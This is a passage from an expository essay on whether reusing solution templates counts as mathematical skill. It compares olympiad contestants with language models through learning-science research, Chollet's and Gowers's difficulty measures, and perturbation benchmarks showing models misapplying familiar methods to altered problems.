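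With some invented numbers, suppose the block weighs 10 newtons and falls 0.4 metres before it touches the spring, whose stiffness is 100 newtons per metre. If the spring shortens by at most x metres, the expert's method gives

10(0.4 + x) = ½ × 100 × x²,

so x = 0.4. The novice's method gives 10 = 100x, so x = 0.1. That is where the block would eventually come to rest, but the falling block goes four times as far before it stops. Both solvers retrieved something they had learned, and both formulas the novice used are correct. The expert was better because her schema was a better one and she checked that it fitted.

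Chi and colleagues also asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had circled too. The novices apparently noticed the important words but couldn't do as much with them.

Anyone who says that models only match patterns has to say which patterns, because sorting problems by physical law and sorting them by whether they mention a spring are both pattern matching. Engineers have deliberately trained small language models to do the first kind of sorting. *Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of programs that solve arithmetic word problems, describes a method that teaches a model to treat two problems as similar if their solutions have the same template, and as different if the operations differ. A problem about babysitting for 50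 minutes at $12 an hour would belong with one about a tap that runs for 50 minutes at 12 litres an hour, because both need 12/60 × 50.

Huang and colleagues also note that the earliest programs of this kind used rules and templates written by hand, which couldn't cope with the variety of real problems. Besides templates, the programs needed a flexible way to match them to new wording. This supports the view that much of the skill is in choosing and fitting a template.

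### How people acquire their templates

Students can learn templates faster by studying worked solutions than by solving practice problems. Sweller and Cooper (1985) ran five experiments. The first compared students in Year 9, Year 11 and university, and found that the more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at distinguishing similar-looking ones that needed different methods. In the other four, some students learned algebra from worked examples and others from ordinary practice problems. Those who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, they took about half the time and made about a fifth as many errors.

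But the benefit disappeared when problems differed even modestly in structure from the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know a general rule of algebra only through a limited number of schemas, and may need a lot of practice with many kinds of problem before they can abstract the rule. This counts against the idea that people naturally grasp the principle while models merely store cases, because these students were storing cases. It also means that having a template is an early stage of skill, and that a model that failed on every modest variation would be doing about as well as a beginner.

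More worked examples don't help every student. Adeniji and Baker (2023) gave worked examples of complex algebra problems to students aged 14 to 15 and tested 72 of them before the lessons, straight after and again later. Scores rose after the lessons, but some of the gain was lost by the last test. They found that weaker students benefited more and that the effect fully reversed for the strongest students. The usual explanation is that guidance interferes with the learning of students who already have a suitable schema. If so, these students need something other than more worked solutions.

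Olympiad training combines studying solutions with a lot of practice on varied problems. The problems in Lee and Kessler's handout need different invariants, so a student can't get through the sheet by repeating one solution. Contestants who have read dozens of olympiad books may find that one or two problems on a new paper remind them of something they have seen, and still have a lot of work to do to solve them.

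Teachers encourage this preparation because they think it makes students better at mathematics. People don't treat it as cheating or as a reason to doubt a medal.

### The same standard for people and machines

These facts lead to an equal-standard argument. When a trained contestant solves a new problem, we call the contestant good at mathematics, even though we know the solution relied on techniques and templates from training. So if a model solves the same problem in the same way, its use of templates can't by itself show that it lacks the skill.

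The argument shows only that reusing templates is not, by itself, a reason to doubt a model's mathematical skill. It doesn't establish that any model has that skill, and a sceptic could still point to some other difference between the model and the contestant. The argument also doesn't apply to recall of a specific problem, which olympiad organisers try to prevent among contestants too.

Reserving the word "skill" for people who find something new would be a strange use of it. A sceptic could do so by accepting the equal standard and concluding that contestants who apply templates aren't doing real mathematics either. Turing's paper includes a comparison that suits this position. He likened most minds to a pile of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion of minds can turn one idea into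 a whole theory. But if only these minds have skill, most people who pass university mathematics exams don't have it, and "creativity" would be a better word for what they lack.

Another response is that the model may not be solving the problem the way a person does. Two solvers can both use templates while only one checks the conditions, as with the expert and the novice in the spring problem. The objection is fair, but it concerns how well a solver uses templates, and people can use them badly too. In Abraham Luchins's experiments with water-jar puzzles, people who had practised one method kept using it when a much shorter one was available. Judging people and models equally would mean giving careful solvers more credit than careless ones.

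A follower of Block might object that whether something counts as skill depends on the inner process, and that we know much less about a model's process than about a person's. Turing's reply to a related argument about consciousness applies here. He wrote that, on the most extreme form of that argument, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. People avoid arguing endlessly over this by adopting what he called the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. IMO graders likewise assess the written proof without inspecting how the contestant found it.

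The convention is reasonable among people partly because people are so similar. A grader who has solved olympiad problems knows roughly what a teenager needs to produce a good proof, but can't assume that a model needed the same things. The equal-standard argument strongly supports the claim that using templates doesn't disqualify a solver. It is weaker support for the claim that equal scores mean equal ability, mainly because the models were trained on so much text.

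### Does wider reading spoil the comparison?

Even a contestant who reads dozens of books sees only a small fraction of published olympiad problems, while a model may have trained on most of them. The two could therefore earn the same score even if one had to invent much more than the other.

An example from Pólya shows how much work prior reading can save. A solver has to find a plane that contains a given line and cuts the volume of a regular octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, in half. The trick is to notice that the octahedron has a centre of symmetry, and to replace the problem with a more general one about any solid with such a centre. Any plane through the centre cuts such a solid in half, so the answer is the plane that contains both the line and the centre. Pólya said that inventing the general problem was the main achievement, and that only a minor part of the work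 remained after it. Someone who had already read about the general problem would still have to recognise that it applied, but wouldn't have to invent it.

A simple model shows how this could affect predictions. Suppose a solver always recalls the ideas it has seen and has to invent each of the others independently. A contestant who lacks two of the ideas for a problem, and has a 1/2 chance of inventing each one, will solve it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An AI model that lacks only one idea, and has a 1/4 chance of inventing it, has the same chance of solving the problem. They will score the same on such problems, on average, although the contestant is twice as likely to invent a given missing idea.

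If both then attempt a problem for which each lacks three ideas, the contestant's chance of solving it is (1/2)³, or 12.5%, while the AI model's is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. Their equal contest scores would not have predicted this eightfold difference.

Defenders of template reuse can argue that breadth of knowledge is part of competence, as we accept when judging people. Pólya wrote that a solver who knows only the definition of a parabola must work from it, while one who knows many theorems about parabolas may find one that solves the problem. We wouldn't consider the second solver worse at mathematics for having an easier time. Universities want mathematicians who know the literature, and colleagues value someone who can point out that a lemma from another field will finish a proof.

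In the simple model, this answer means that the AI model's reading will keep helping. If a new problem needs three ideas that the contestant lacks, but two of them are in the literature, the AI model may lack only one. It then succeeds 25% of the time against the contestant's 12.5%, although it is still less inventive. So whether wide reading spoils the comparison depends on what the scores are for. We should count the reading if we want to predict who will solve more problems that existing ideas can mostly handle, but separate it from invention if we want to predict who will do better when the important ideas don't exist yet.

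Pólya's difficulty of choosing among too many related problems must be much greater for a solver that has seen nearly all of them. Recognising a connection also doesn't guarantee a solution, as the models' failure on the Gabriel graph problem showed. A model can partly make up for poor choices by trying a great many approaches, which a contestant with four and a half hours for three problems can't do, so success after thousands of attempts is weaker evidence of choosing well than success after two or three.

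The analogy with human breadth fails in one respect. A 17-year-old who has absorbed 50 books of olympiad problems has shown an ability to learn quickly, since most people who tried would remember little of the material and be able to use even less. The student's breadth is evidence of talent as well as a form of competence. A model's breadth comes mostly from the amount of text and computing power its developers used. It deserves the same credit as competence, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ideas.

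## The case that skill is relative to what the solver already knew

If what we can infer from a correct proof depends on what the solver had read, perhaps nobody can judge whether the proof shows skill without knowing what that was. On this view, "template or skill?" is an incomplete question, like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where. We can't determine whether IMO 2026 Problem 1 calls for invention by studying the problem more closely, because that depends on who is solving it.

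The view that skill is relative to what the solver already knew is plausible but hard to apply, because we need some way to describe that knowledge. The Swedish education researcher Johan Lithner, François Chollet, the philosopher Margaret Boden and Timothy Gowers have each proposed something that helps, though they were not all trying to measure the same thing.

### Lithner: what was in the textbook

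A child has three pairs of pants and four shirts and wants to know how many outfits they make. Lithner (2012), in *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning*, points out that this may be a problem for a third-grader but is routine for a seventh-grader, who multiplies 3 by 4. Once the third-grader has solved several such tasks and noticed that multiplication works, or a teacher has explained it, every task of this type becomes routine for that child too. So whether a task is a problem depends on both the task and the solver.

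Lithner divides reasoning into imitative and creative. Imitative reasoning is memorised when the solver recalls a complete answer and writes it down. It is algorithmic when the solver recalls a procedure and carries it out, and only a careless slip can spoil the result. Using a solution template without having to change it is algorithmic reasoning in this sense.

Reasoning is creative if it meets three conditions. The line of thought must be new to the solver, or one the solver had forgotten and rebuilds. The solver must have some argument for why it should work. And that argument must depend on mathematical properties that matter to the task, so a student who thinks 9/15 is larger than 2/3 because 9 and 15 are larger numbers doesn't qualify. A modest solution that everyone else already knows can still be creative for the person who makes it.

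To apply the framework to an exam, researchers need a rule for deciding what students already know. Johansson (2016), in *Mathematical Reasoning Requirements in Swedish National Physics Tests*, used the students' textbooks as a proxy for that knowledge. For each exam task, she wrote a solution that an average student might produce, noted the features that could remind a student of a method, and searched the textbooks for tasks with similar features and a similar solution. If she found at least three, she assumed that students would remember the method and classified the task as imitative. One was enough if the handbook allowed in the exam also contained a formula or definition to guide them. She classified a task as requiring creative reasoning if no kind of imitation was sufficient and the solution depended on a relevant mathematical property.

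One task asks students for the average power of a weightlifter who raises a 219 kg barbell 2.1 metres in 5 seconds, which is about 900 watts. The physics textbook had an almost identical barbell example and several similar exercises, so the task was classified as imitative. Another task shows two syringes and asks which gives the lower pressure if the nurse pushes equally hard on both. The answer is the wider one, because pressure is force divided by area. Many people would find this easier than the barbell task, but Johansson classified it as creative because the textbook had only one similar example and one similar exercise, and one more exercise might have changed that classification.

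About a third of the 209 tasks Johansson analysed required creative reasoning. University exams may require less. *A study of creative reasoning opportunities in assessments in undergraduate calculus courses* (Mac an Bhaird, Nolan and colleagues, 2017) reports that Ewa Bergqvist classified the questions in 16 introductory calculus exams from four Swedish universities and found that students could solve 70% of them by imitation. A student could pass 15 of the 16 exams without any creative reasoning. Bergqvist's later study, *University Mathematics Teachers' Views on the Required Reasoning*, found that teachers thought more demanding exams would be too hard and fail too many students. Homework is similar. *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning* (Lithner, 2017) cites a study of textbooks from 12 countries in which students could solve 79% of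 the tasks by imitating a given procedure, and another 13% with minor changes to one.

These results, which are about human students, support the sceptic's claim that a good score can come from stored methods. But anyone who dismisses a model's exam result for that reason should also dismiss most passes in first-year calculus.

Lithner's group has also deliberately varied what students know beforehand. Students see a row of four squares built from 13 matches and must work out how many matches a row of six needs. One group also gets the formula y = 3x + 1, where x is the number of squares. The other group has to notice that the first square takes four matches and each further square takes three. Both should answer 19. In a test a week later, according to Lithner's preliminary analysis, students who had practised without formulas on average answered more questions correctly, and did so faster.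 An answer of 19 was therefore better evidence of what a student could do later if the student had reached it without the formula.

The classification rule is crude, but it did well when other researchers compared its predictions with the reasoning students actually used on mathematics tests. Students solved only 3% of the tasks with less creative reasoning than the rule predicted, and on another 4% they used more creative reasoning or failed. Mac an Bhaird and colleagues, who classified 632 tasks from three Irish calculus courses, found the classification harder to apply to more advanced mathematics. Two raters agreed on whether a task was imitative or creative 98% of the time for business students, 91% for science students and only 71% for students of pure mathematics.

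The raters had trouble deciding what was "new" or "trivial" to a student, and had to imagine a typical member of each class. They also met long integrals that required no new step but required students to choose and connect many familiar ones. Under the rule these are imitative, but Mac an Bhaird and colleagues suggested a separate category for them. The same problem arises with language models, since a proof made entirely of known steps can still be hard to assemble.

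### Chollet: skill relative to knowledge and practice

Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence comes with a formula. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into skill at new tasks. He warns that unlimited knowledge or practice lets developers "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task without the system becoming any better at generalising. Slightly simplified, the formula is

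intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The terms mean the following:

- The average runs over a chosen scope of tasks, since Chollet thinks that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks.
- θ is the skill threshold, the score at which we say that a system has solved the task. ω is the value we place on reaching it. The evaluator chooses both.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training with its situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only those curricula after which the system reaches the threshold, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.
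- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- E stands for experience, the share that it receives during training. Only information that is both relevant to the task and new to the system counts.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing if we combine the starting system with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

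Chollet uses the lengths of computer programs to measure how much of a task's solution a system already had at the start. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but producing it from the system's starting state takes only 800 more bits. The starting state supplies the other 200 bits, so the system's priors are 200/1,000, or 0.2.

Generalisation difficulty is the least obvious term. Chollet gives the example of a learner who sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The very short rule that positive numbers are true fits both examples, but it fails when the learner then meets −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one would have got −0.1 right. The old invariant for the gcd-and-lcm board is a bit like the short rule, because it works on every practice board of the old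 kind but fails on the IMO's board.

In an invented example, two systems both reach the threshold on a 1,000-bit task. The first starts with 200 of the bits, gets 400 from training and supplies the other 400 itself. Its value for GD / (P + E) is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The second starts with 900 bits, gets 50 from training and supplies 50, so its value is 0.05/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. Their skill is the same, but the first scores nearly 13 times as high because it was given less and supplied more itself. This relative view explains why high scores on school word problems did not impress Chollet.

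The fraction is only as accurate as our knowledge of P and E. Chollet therefore wants a fair test to list all the prior knowledge it assumes, and to assume only what people are born with or acquire very early, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. It should avoid language, learned symbols and any task that people may have trained for, such as chess. An olympiad problem breaks all of these rules. So Chollet's theory explains why a contest score is ambiguous but gives no way to correct it.

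Another problem with the formula is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that a fixed amount can greatly change a fraction. If a task needs 1 missing bit out of 100, its generalisation difficulty is 1/100. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. Even if we agreed on one language, no program could compute these shortest lengths in general, or even estimate them to within a fixed error.

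Gurevich doesn't think this invalidates Chollet's approach, because the mathematics serves mainly as inspiration. That seems right, since Chollet says his definition is meant to be useful and isn't the only valid one. Still, we shouldn't expect the formula to give numerical scores for a language model and a 17-year-old.

### Boden: new to whom?

Boden writes about creativity in general, which she sees as a normal part of human intelligence. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) divides it into three forms. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Her earlier paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence* describes the other two. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, which is roughly an established style of thinking with its own rules. The result may be unexpected, but people can see at once that it obeys the rules. Transformational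 creativity changes the space itself, making possible ideas that could not have arisen before.

In mathematics, a contestant who tries one candidate invariant after another on a new board is exploring. Dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which made new geometries possible, was transformational. Joining Euclid's algorithm to the exponents in Problem 1 looks combinational, but that depends on the solver. The older gcd-and-lcm board and the game of repeated subtraction are only four problems apart in Lee and Kessler's handout, so a student who did both last week would already have the two ideas close together in mind.

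Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are historically new, which nobody has had before. Lithner calls the first kind creative. Most of the argument about language models is also about the first kind, since everyone agrees that a proof of an open problem is historically new, and the sceptic wants to know how big a step it was for the model.

Boden's three forms of creativity depend on how large we take a conceptual space to be, and her definitions don't settle that. Ideas are familiar or unfamiliar to somebody, and the larger that somebody's conceptual space, the less lies outside it. If we count everything a model has read as one space, almost any proof becomes exploration, whereas if we count each field as its own space, any use of number theory in geometry becomes a striking combination. Once we have chosen the size of the space, Boden's terms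 are useful for describing a solution, and the OMEGA benchmark has adapted them for testing models on mathematics.

Experiments on combinational creativity raise the same question. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, gave 35 language models pairs of unrelated things and asked for connections and inventions. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model noted that mattresses host dust mites and whales host barnacles. By analogy with a vacuum cleaner that removes the mites, it proposed a drone that grooms whales. The 75 people who tried the same tasks scored below nearly every model. But about one in five of the models' inventions shared properties with another model's invention for the same pair, and this was 2.3 times as likely when both models came from the same company. An idea that looks original to a human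 judge may be obvious for systems with similar training. The tasks weren't mathematical, so we can't infer from them how often this happens with proofs.

### Gowers: how many hints would an expert need?

Gowers and his group at Cambridge wanted to know what makes a mathematics problem difficult. Their idea was to measure a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct it. Gowers described this in May 2026 in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a collection of mathematicians' responses to an OpenAI model's solution of a famous problem in geometry. He calls the measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after the theory of shortest programs that Chollet also uses. We will call it hint length.

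The hints might resemble the parts of a long exam question that lead a student through a proof. To count their bits, Gowers imagines a book that translates bit strings into hints, with short codes for common advice. "Look for a counterexample" might be just 0, and "look for a proof" just 1. If an idea is in the literature, experts who know it need no hint, and those who don't may need only a generic "look it up". This measure of a proof's difficulty therefore excludes what experts already know.

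Length alone isn't quite the right measure, because an expert without a hint could try every possible one. There are 2^k strings of k bits. Gowers therefore suggests something like

difficulty = 2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the hint is known. If k = 10 and t = 2,000, the difficulty is 1,024 + 2,000 = 3,024. If k = 30, the first term is 1,073,741,824, so the difficulty is over a billion and t hardly matters. Each extra bit doubles the first term. Going from 10 bits to 11 adds 1,024, which is worth it only if the longer hint saves the expert more than 1,024 units of time.

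One of the two corrections Gowers mentions is for hints that are short but very surprising. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit in the book, but it is worth much more to an expert who is almost sure the statement is true. Gowers gives no formula, but a standard one from information theory counts a hint to which the expert gave probability p as log₂(1/p) bits. If the expert thought there was a 1 in 64 chance of a counterexample, the hint counts as six bits instead of one. In the example with k = 10, this raises k to 15 and the difficulty from 3,024 to 34,768.

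The other correction is for search time. The formula counts each wrong hint as one unit of time, but an expert has to work on a hint for a while before giving up on it. Testing all 1,024 hints for the full 2,000 units each would take about two million units. An expert would abandon many of them sooner, so the true figure is probably between 3,024 and two million. Gowers treats the measure as an informal idea that still needs work.

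Lithner's rule puts Problem 1 and a major theorem in the same category if both need a new step, whereas hint length measures roughly how far each lies from what experts know. Hint length also separates a proof that needs a surprising idea, which has a large k, from one that needs a lot of patient calculation, which has a large t. But Gowers measures from what an expert knows, and the solver who found the proof may have known much more or much less.

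### When the solver has read most of mathematics

Mathematicians' reactions to the proof that prompted Gowers's essay show how much the starting point matters. The model kept a set of prime numbers fixed and varied the number system, making it more and more complicated. Arul Shankar wrote in the same collection that this change of perspective is familiar in some parts of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, had thought of letting the complexity grow but called it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Although both are experts, they would have needed different hints to find the proof.

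We can usually say something about what a person already knew. Johansson could gather a student's textbooks, for example. Nobody can do this with the training data of most leading models, because their developers don't publish it. Even when the data is public, as with Olmo 3, finding everything related to one problem is a research project. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to Alon and colleagues, noted that when human authors fail to cite closely related work, colleagues assume that they didn't know it and had the idea independently. This assumption fails for a model because it is "in some sense" familiar with all of that work.

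Even if we had a complete list of what a model saw in training, we would still need to know what it had learned. Counting a task as imitative when the solver has seen three similar exercises is reasonable for Swedish teenagers, because researchers compared that rule with what students did. A model may have seen a method once and be unable to use it, or seen it ten thousand times in forms we wouldn't recognise as similar. If we applied the rule to everything on the internet, nearly every contest problem would count as imitative, including, strangely, some that models can't solve.

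It is also unclear who the "expert" should be. We could define the expert as someone who knows everything the model has read, but no such person exists to tell us which hints would be enough. We could instead use the model as its own expert and give it longer and longer hints until it succeeds. This would work for problems it can't yet solve. But for a proof it found unaided, the hint length k is zero and the only difficulty left is t, the time it took. We would then be measuring how much computing the model used, not whether it had an idea. An older model, trained before the proof appeared, would be a better reference point, though it too would know things that nobody has listed.

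Calling the relative quantity "skill" is also odd. Lithner's seventh-grader reasons less creatively about shirts and pants than the third-grader does, but is better at mathematics. A mathematician who spends a year learning new techniques turns many hard problems into routine ones, yet on the relative view each of those solutions now shows less skill. Chollet avoids this oddity by calling the result of learning "skill" and the efficiency of learning "intelligence". On those definitions, the relative view is compatible with the claim that a well-read template user is skilled. It concerns what we can infer from one success about how the solver will do on the next, less familiar problem.

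For that purpose it is largely right, as the example of the contestant and the AI model with equal scores showed. But it is hard to apply in practice, because all four proposals require an account of what the solver already knew, which we can seldom give for a model. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by comparing a solver with itself. If they slightly change a problem that a model solves, so that the original method no longer works, the model brings the same prior knowledge to both versions.

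## Whether solvers notice when a template does not apply

Suppose we change one detail of IMO 2026 Problem 1. Confucius still picks two integers m and n greater than 1, but now he replaces them with gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n), without dividing the lcm by the gcd. If the board starts with 12 and 18, it becomes 6 and 36. The gcd of 6 and 36 is 6 and their lcm is 36, so further moves change nothing. Two numbers above 1 remain, so a solver who repeats the IMO solution's conclusion that exactly one number above 1 remains is wrong.

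The mistake is easy to make because half of the old proof still works. For each prime, the gcd of the exponents on the board never changes. But the argument that the moves must end fails. In the original problem, a move on two numbers with a common factor removes at least one prime factor. Here the new entries multiply to mn, so a move removes no prime factors, and the score from the old proof is 8 both before and after the move on 12 and 18.

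A solver who happens to check 4 and 9 might think the old answer is right, because they become 1 and 36, which leaves one number above 1. Once the board has settled, the number of entries above 1 equals the largest number of starting entries that share a prime factor. The old answer is therefore right only when no two starting numbers share a prime factor.

Supporters of all three positions can agree that skill includes checking whether a template applies, which separated the physics expert from the novice on the spring problem. Whether models make this check is the remaining question, and it is a factual one.

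The altered board wouldn't be a very good test, because the older contest problems, including the one from HMMT, use the same rule, so a model could retrieve their template instead. A better variant would have no well-known template. For example, Confucius could write lcm(m, n) and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). Then 12 and 18 become 36 and 6, which never change again, while 2 and 3 become 6 and 6, then 6 and 1. The solver has to work out which parts of the old proof still hold.

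### The MATH-Perturb experiment

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with 279 problems from MATH, a collection of American contest questions. They used only the hardest of its five levels because the best models already solved more than 90% of the whole collection. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a same-method variant of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a changed-method variant, which it does not. Both variants had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer.

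In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three people picked at random sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the changed-method variant, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition and the probability is 1/36.

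The writers checked their own variants, and a second annotator checked each answer independently. The team also reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the official answer. They tested 18 models without letting them run code, because a short program that tries every case can solve many of the problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

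| Model | Original | Same-method | Changed-method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Huang and colleagues highlight drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which are the differences between the last two columns. These models date from late 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The design is still worth understanding because later tests have the same difficulties.

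The same-method set is needed because any edit to a problem can lower a score, either by making a memorised answer useless or by introducing an error or an awkward phrase. MetaMath-13B, a small model, had apparently memorised some of the training problems. It scored 32% on originals from the part of MATH that developers may train on, but only 7% on their same-method variants. On originals from the part reserved for testing it scored 5%, and on their variants 8%. o1-mini did slightly better on the same-method variants than on the originals, so neither recall of specific problems nor clumsy editing can explain much of its later fall.

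Extra difficulty could explain some of the lost marks, though. The writers were supposed to make the changed-method variants require harder mathematics. For instance, they raised the degree of a polynomial, made a number too large to try every case, or removed a symmetry that had kept the calculation short. A careful student who checked every condition would lose marks on such problems too. The comparison lacks a second control, a set of equally hard problems that don't resemble familiar ones. If a model scored the same on those as on the variants, the familiar template would not have lowered its score.

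Without that control, we have to look at the errors themselves. Huang and colleagues looked at cases where a model failed the changed-method variant but had solved the original or the same-method variant. After reading 20 errors, they estimated that misapplied memory caused 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If those shares hold for all such cases, misapplied memory would account for about 22 of o1-mini's failures and 29 of Claude's. That is 8 and 10 percentage points, or roughly half of each model's fall in accuracy. But o1-mini's 8 errors out of 20 would fit a true share from about 20% to 64%, so "half" is a rough guess.

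Some errors are stronger signs of blind template reuse than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new seating problem to the old one without checking whether the old template applied. It reasoned that all three people must sit consecutively and answered 1/12. Another problem originally asks for every integer that satisfies an equation, while its variant changes the equation and asks for the smallest solution. o1-mini correctly found the new solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both. This is a weaker sign of blind reuse because o1-mini did the new mathematics and misread the question.

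When Huang and colleagues ran each problem 20 times, Claude solved the seating problem in half of the runs and o1-mini solved the other problem in three-quarters, so both models could notice that the template didn't apply but didn't do so reliably. Models also rarely gave the original problem's answer to the variant. On the changed-method set, o1-mini did this in 9 of its 60 errors, and most models did it in fewer than one error in ten. Recall of a specific problem therefore accounts for little of the fall in accuracy.

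### Showing the original first

If a model reuses a template without checking that it applies, putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt should hurt its performance on the changed-method variants. On the same-method variants, this helped nearly every model, as expected, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 58% to 83%. On the changed-method variants, the gains and losses partly cancelled out. With the original in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously missed and missed 24 it had previously solved, so its score did not change.

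Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to a misleading example. Some of the losses probably came from chance, because a model that solves a problem in half of its runs will often switch between right and wrong with no change in the prompt. Huang and colleagues also showed o1-mini an unrelated problem from the same subject, and it scored 76% on the changed-method set, compared with 78.5% when it saw the original problem. On balance, the original did no harm, though it may have helped on some problems and hurt on others.

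The effect is stronger in programming. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1 never produced a particular solution to any of five coding problems on its own. After a user suggested that solution, it produced it in all 50 attempts on three of the five. But users often want a model to follow their suggestions, so this is better evidence that models are easy to steer than that they fail to check whether a template applies.

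### When the altered problem is easier

One way to rule out extra difficulty is to make the altered problem trivial. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

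OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the original problems and 30% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and the average drop across all the models was 52 points. A few dozen of the altered problems had no solution, and no model recognised this more than 15% of the time. Training may contribute to this failure. When a training program rewards a model for matching a known answer, every practice problem has an answer, and the model gets no reward for pointing out a flaw in the question.

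In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps by comparing models with and without a long chain of reasoning on altered versions of 84 contest problems and 80 well-known puzzles. One puzzle changes the rabbit-breeding problem that produces the Fibonacci sequence by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated Fibonacci numbers anyway.

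Longer reasoning usually lowered scores. The language model Qwen3-32B solved 68% of the puzzles with its reasoning mode off and 37% with it on. On altered AIME problems, it scored 43% with the mode off and 30% with it on. It scored 73% on original AIME problems with the mode on, so the reasoning mode wasn't weak in general.

Jang and colleagues then used another language model to judge whether the opening paragraphs of each attempt took account of the stated conditions. For Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, 96% of attempts did. The reasoning usually acknowledged the unusual condition at first and dismissed it later. In wrong attempts, the text also increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem as it went on. Cutting the reasoning short isn't much of a remedy, because it raised the score on altered AIME problems from 30% to 51% but lowered the score on the originals from 73% to 29%.

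These numbers depend on the official answers being right, and there is some doubt about that for the contest problems. A small language model proposed the alterations, o4-mini filtered them, and a person reviewed the results. Yet o4-mini then solved only 19% of the altered AIME problems. It may have been as rigid as the other models, or some of the questions may allow more than one reading.

### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

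The models may have noticed the change and treated it as a mistake. Someone who asks when two cars driving away from each other will meet has probably made a slip, and a helpful assistant might answer the question the person meant to ask. Jang and colleagues found that some models explicitly wrote that a condition must be a typing error or a bad translation, and one treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo.

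To test whether models fail because they take the altered wording for a misprint, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the altered problems from 30% to 41%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 23% to 26%. The average gap between scores on the original and altered problems shrank from 52 points to 47. Jang and colleagues added similar hints, and the most helpful one raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, still far below its 73% on the originals. So mistaking alterations for misprints explains part of the failure, and more of it for some models than for others.

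The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no answer. A general warning to be careful seems to make models less likely to apply templates that don't fit but more likely to reject ones that do, and a good applicability check has to avoid both errors.

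It is hard for a single test to rule out both that the edited problem was harder and that the solver took the edit for a misprint. If an edit makes a problem trivial, it looks like a mistake, because nobody would normally ask such a problem. An edit that produces a sensible new contest problem, as in *MATH-Perturb*, avoids this but tends to make the problem harder. The altered blackboard problem does fairly well on both counts, since its rule is natural and two small numbers are enough to show that the old answer is wrong.

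A model that suspects a misprint should say so. A person who silently answers a different question in an exam gets no marks, and a mathematician who relies on a proof needs to know which statement it proves. The best reply to the question about the cars would be that they never meet, but that the answer is 2.3 hours if the user meant that they were driving towards each other.

### Newer models

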